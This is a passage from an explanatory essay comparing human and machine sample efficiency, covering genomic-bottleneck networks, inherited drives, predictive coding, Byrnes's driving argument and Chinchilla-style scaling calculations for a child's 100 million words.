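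These networks had a head start but did not learn faster. On the photographs, they began further up the same learning curve as networks with random weights. This is a problem for the idea that inherited structure explains why people learn *new* tasks quickly, since a head start on one task helps with another only if it transfers.

Transfer to new tasks was mixed. A network built from the digit genome learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The photograph genome helped much more with reading house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights of a trained network had the same effect, so the genome had kept whatever was useful in them.

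Compression itself sometimes helped. Simulated cheetahs that learned to run without a genome often found odd solutions, such as sliding along on their backs, while those built from a genome ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the cheetahs built from a genome adapted after several hundred attempts, and the others took much longer. A small genome seems unable to encode tricks that work in only one setting. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks with a memory, which did as well on two tasks as directly trained networks despite far greater compression.

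Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their method differs from evolution. It put what each generation learned directly back into the genome, whereas the only feedback in natural selection is the number of surviving offspring. The experiment shows that a small genome can hold a lot of skill, but not that evolution put the skills people need for new tasks into the human genome.

### Inherited drives

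Evolution may have had more influence on what people want to learn than on what they know. The LessWrong essay that replied to Steven Byrnes discusses the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's suggestion that the genome specifies rewards, such as relief from hunger, other people's approval and the satisfaction of curiosity. These rewards would steer a child towards useful experience, and specifying them would take up little of the genome.

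Rewarding curiosity let a program learn the hardest Atari games, but not quickly. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that most programs never find any. DeepMind's Agent57, which got an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. But according to a 2022 paper by Steven Kapturowski and colleagues, it needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, which is about 40 years at normal speed.

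Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions act as a value function, which in reinforcement learning is a running estimate of how well things are going. A learner with a good value function can notice a mistake before seeing the final result. He thinks this is how a teenager can correct bad driving without constant feedback from a teacher.

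But a fear of crashing doesn't help a driver who doesn't know what leads to a crash. Somebody who winces when they drift over a white line has learned what the line means, and that the lorry on the other side is heavy and can't stop quickly. Even if drives such as fear matter as much as Sutskever thinks, they work through experience, by affecting which experiences a child seeks and what the child learns from them.

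### Must people have a better way of learning?

Sutskever argues that people learn by a better method, since they become good at mathematics and programming, for which evolution can't have prepared them. He concludes that what makes people good learners is "probably not so much a complicated prior" but something more fundamental.

But students can come to these subjects with a learned prior, and they get a lot of it from school. Five hours of mathematics a week, 36 weeks a year, for twelve years adds up to about 2,200 hours before university.

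Children's slow start in mathematics also counts against Sutskever's conclusion. A child who knows what "one" means typically takes months to learn "two", while a student who already knows algebra can pick up new notation in minutes. If people had a learning method so good that prior knowledge hardly mattered, the child should learn quickly too. Brain maturity may explain part of the difference, but the difference is what we would expect if people rely on a learned prior.

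One of Sutskever's examples is harder for the developmental account to explain. He described two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does very well after 100. Patel asked what the second student had done beforehand that would correspond to pre-training. Sutskever replied that such people have "it", and that he had known one at university. Two students on the same course have probably had fairly similar childhoods, so a hundredfold difference in practice would suggest that they differ in something else, perhaps a partly inherited ability to learn. This is only a story, and the childhoods may have differed more than they appear to. But the developmental account is better at explaining why people in general learn quickly than why some learn much more quickly than others.

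Sutskever's case for a better learning method is stronger over a whole lifetime, because childhood and school give a student a hundred thousand times fewer words than a language model gets. He declined to tell Patel what the method might be. One candidate is predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns. Engineers usually train networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and changes all the weights accordingly. In predictive coding, the network first receives the right answer. Activity in its middle layers then settles into a compromise between the input and that answer before the weights change.

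Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, compare backpropagation with predictive coding in a tiny network with one input and two outputs. Both outputs start at 1, but the first should be −1. Backpropagation corrects the first output but disturbs the second, which was already right. By their equations, the first small step moves the correct output half as far as the wrong one. In predictive coding it moves 0.4 times as far, so the network keeps slightly more of its earlier learning. This advantage is larger in deep, narrow networks and in networks that are already trained.

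That last result suggests that a better learning method might help most when the learner already has plenty of experience, in which case the two explanations would be compatible. But Oliviers and colleagues worked with small networks, and the LessWrong essay argues that brain-inspired learning rules have so far failed to match backpropagation at large scale. These rules have to work within the limits of living cells, which computers don't have.

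### Eighteen years, then thirty hours

Byrnes makes a more careful version of the argument from driving. He accepts that the teenager's earlier experience makes the usual comparison with robotaxis unfair, but says nobody knows how to give a machine the same advantage. He argues that no existing general learning program would drive like a person after the equivalent of eighteen years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving. If this worked, he says, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

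The essay's author gave Byrnes three answers. One is that the network in a car is too small. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, whereas a brain has about 150 trillion synapses. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari program that plans using its own predictions, could learn to drive as well as a person. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer and about two years of varied driving. Two years of non-stop driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what Byrnes's teenager gets, so much of Byrnes's point stands even if this optimistic estimate is right.

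Machines can also get by with less real experience by planning in a model of the world, as EfficientZero V2 does, or by learning from results simulated in one. Dreamer 4, a program by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game. Earlier programs that learned from recordings used 100 times as much data and did much worse.

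Byrnes gives little weight to savings of this kind. If a chess program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the other 40 million, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. He argues that people can't rehearse nearly that much, because someone who is replaying a memory isn't paying attention to what is in front of them. Sleep may be a partial exception, since animals' brains replay waking experience then. Another reader suggested that people also run large numbers of fast, unconscious simulations, but Byrnes doubts it.

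Finally, the author concedes that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that carries over to new situations, but doesn't expect those ideas to look very different from today's methods.

Byrnes's experiment requires a model to have a human amount of experience and then learn at human speed. GPT-6 Astra has since learned small puzzle games at human speed, but after far more training than eighteen years could supply. No model has met both conditions, and as far as the published work shows, nobody has seriously tried, since the longest recordings from children's head cameras run to only hundreds of hours. The failure Byrnes describes is therefore a reasonable inference from what companies have chosen to do, not an experimental result.

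### What size can and cannot do

The brain's 150 trillion synapses are about 370 times the number of weights in the largest Llama 3.1 model. If the largest current models have around 10 trillion weights, which is the essay's guess, the ratio falls to 15. These comparisons treat one synapse as equivalent to one weight, which may be wrong. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate one simulated neuron in detail, though the brain may not use all that detail.

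Larger networks generally reach a given level of skill with less data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind summed up the results of more than 400 training runs in a formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with a loss of *L* typically gives the correct token a probability of about e<sup>−*L*</sup>. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

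Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original calculation had stopped too early and produced the wrong constants. Their corrected version is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>

The 76 million words that an average child hears by the age of twelve come to about 100 million tokens. The table gives the formula's results for a learner with that much text and for Llama 3.1.

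| Learner | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 with a child's words | 405 billion | 100 million | 0.04 | 2.47 | 4.33 |
| Brain-sized network with a child's words | 150 trillion | 100 million | 0.006 | 2.47 | 4.29 |
| Infinitely large network with a child's words | unlimited | 100 million | 0 | 2.47 | 4.29 |

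With 100 million tokens, the data term is 2.47 whatever the size of the network. Going from the size of Llama to the size of a brain lowers the loss by less than 0.04. A brain-sized network trained on this much data would give the correct next token a probability of about 1.4%, compared with 15% for Llama. To match Llama, it would need 1.7 trillion tokens, which is a ninth of what Llama used but 17,000 times what the child hears. By this formula, size alone cannot explain how children learn from so little language.

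The formula is least reliable here, though. The original runs used at least 5 billion tokens, 50 times what the child gets, and at most about 16 billion weights. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little data for their size because the formula fitted them badly, and a brain learning from the words a child hears is a far more extreme case. Such fits can also be unstable. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two sets of runs on Wikipedia text gave values for *A* of about 4 million and 239.

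Direct experiments are a better guide. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the text at 200 million tokens and varied the size of the network. With the usual training method, a tenfold increase in size improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The large networks were memorising their training text. The best loss was 3.75, close to the 3.73 that the formula gives for an infinitely large network, but the two figures come from different text, so the agreement may be partly luck.

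Larger networks began to do better after the researchers greatly strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small and discourages memorising. They estimated that an infinitely large network would then reach a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained large networks would lower the loss to 3.17, and the usual method would need about five times as much text to match that.

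Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with exactly 100 million tokens. They trained a network with only 1.8 billion weights, saved many versions of it along the way, had most of the later versions learn partly from the one before, and combined their predictions. After a total of 960 passes through the text, the loss was 2.99, well below the 4.29 that the formula gives for a network of any size. They estimate that an ordinary baseline would need about 13 times as much data to match their method.

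So better methods can greatly lower the data term, which supports Sutskever more than the argument from size. But 13 times is small compared with the 150,000 times more text that Llama had than the child. Children also don't hear everything said to them 960 times. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found that single networks start to get worse after about 9 to 14 passes through the data, and that larger ones reach this point sooner.

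All these figures are for text. A large brain might learn more from sight and touch than a smaller one could, and the formula has no term for that. Size could also matter more on a new task than it does in childhood, since large pre-trained networks make better use of a few examples than small ones do. But that advantage depends on the pre-training. Deaf adults who had no language in early childhood presumably have brains about as large as anyone else's, but even after decades of signing they did not match people who had signed from infancy.

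### Choosing what to learn, and learning from others

A learner who can choose what to try next may need very little data. Suppose a toy crane tips over when its load passes a certain weight, and a child wants to find that weight to within a thousandth of the full range. Each attempt shows only whether the crane tips. A child who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten attempts, because each one halves the range and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A child who watches someone else try weights at random would need to see about 2,000 attempts.

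Networks in pre-training are more like the second child. One reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas pre-training mostly uses text that the network did not produce. Reinforcement learning is closer to how people learn.

But the child with the crane could choose well only because of prior knowledge. Testing the middle of the range makes sense if you assume that there is one tipping point and that heavier loads are more likely to tip the crane. Dubey's players explored sensibly when they could recognise keys and ladders, and wandered almost at random when they couldn't. Simulated chicks that could move about freely still failed to learn to recognise an object against a new background. On a new task, then, active choice reduces the number of examples needed mostly by using prior knowledge, and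 to that extent it is part of the developmental account. The urge to explore is probably inherited.

Teaching is more of a separate explanation, because the knowledge comes from someone else's experience. Patel gave the example of junior researchers, who learn a way of thinking from a mentor who talks to them and shows them code, without scoring each step. A driving instructor who says "slow down before the bend, not in it" saves the pupil from learning this through several frightening mistakes. In the experiment by Colas and colleagues, people who read an earlier player's advice needed fewer attempts than people who didn't. Both groups had similar childhoods, so childhood can't explain the difference.

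Still, a program that started from random weights got almost nowhere in the same games, so advice made less difference than whatever the players already had. Advice also works only on someone who understands it. The pupil needs to know what a bend is and to have spent years learning to act on sentences, so teaching depends on early experience.

The essay gives two reasons to doubt that teaching explains much about childhood as a whole. Children learn most things without anything like a curriculum, and BabyLM entrants gained little from ordering their text by difficulty. The second reason is weak, because a fixed order of sentences is a poor imitation of a parent who notices what a child is looking at and names it. Kuhl's Mandarin experiment suggests that such responses matter a great deal at the start of life. How much data they save over a whole childhood is unknown, because the networks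 trained on children's recordings could not ask questions.
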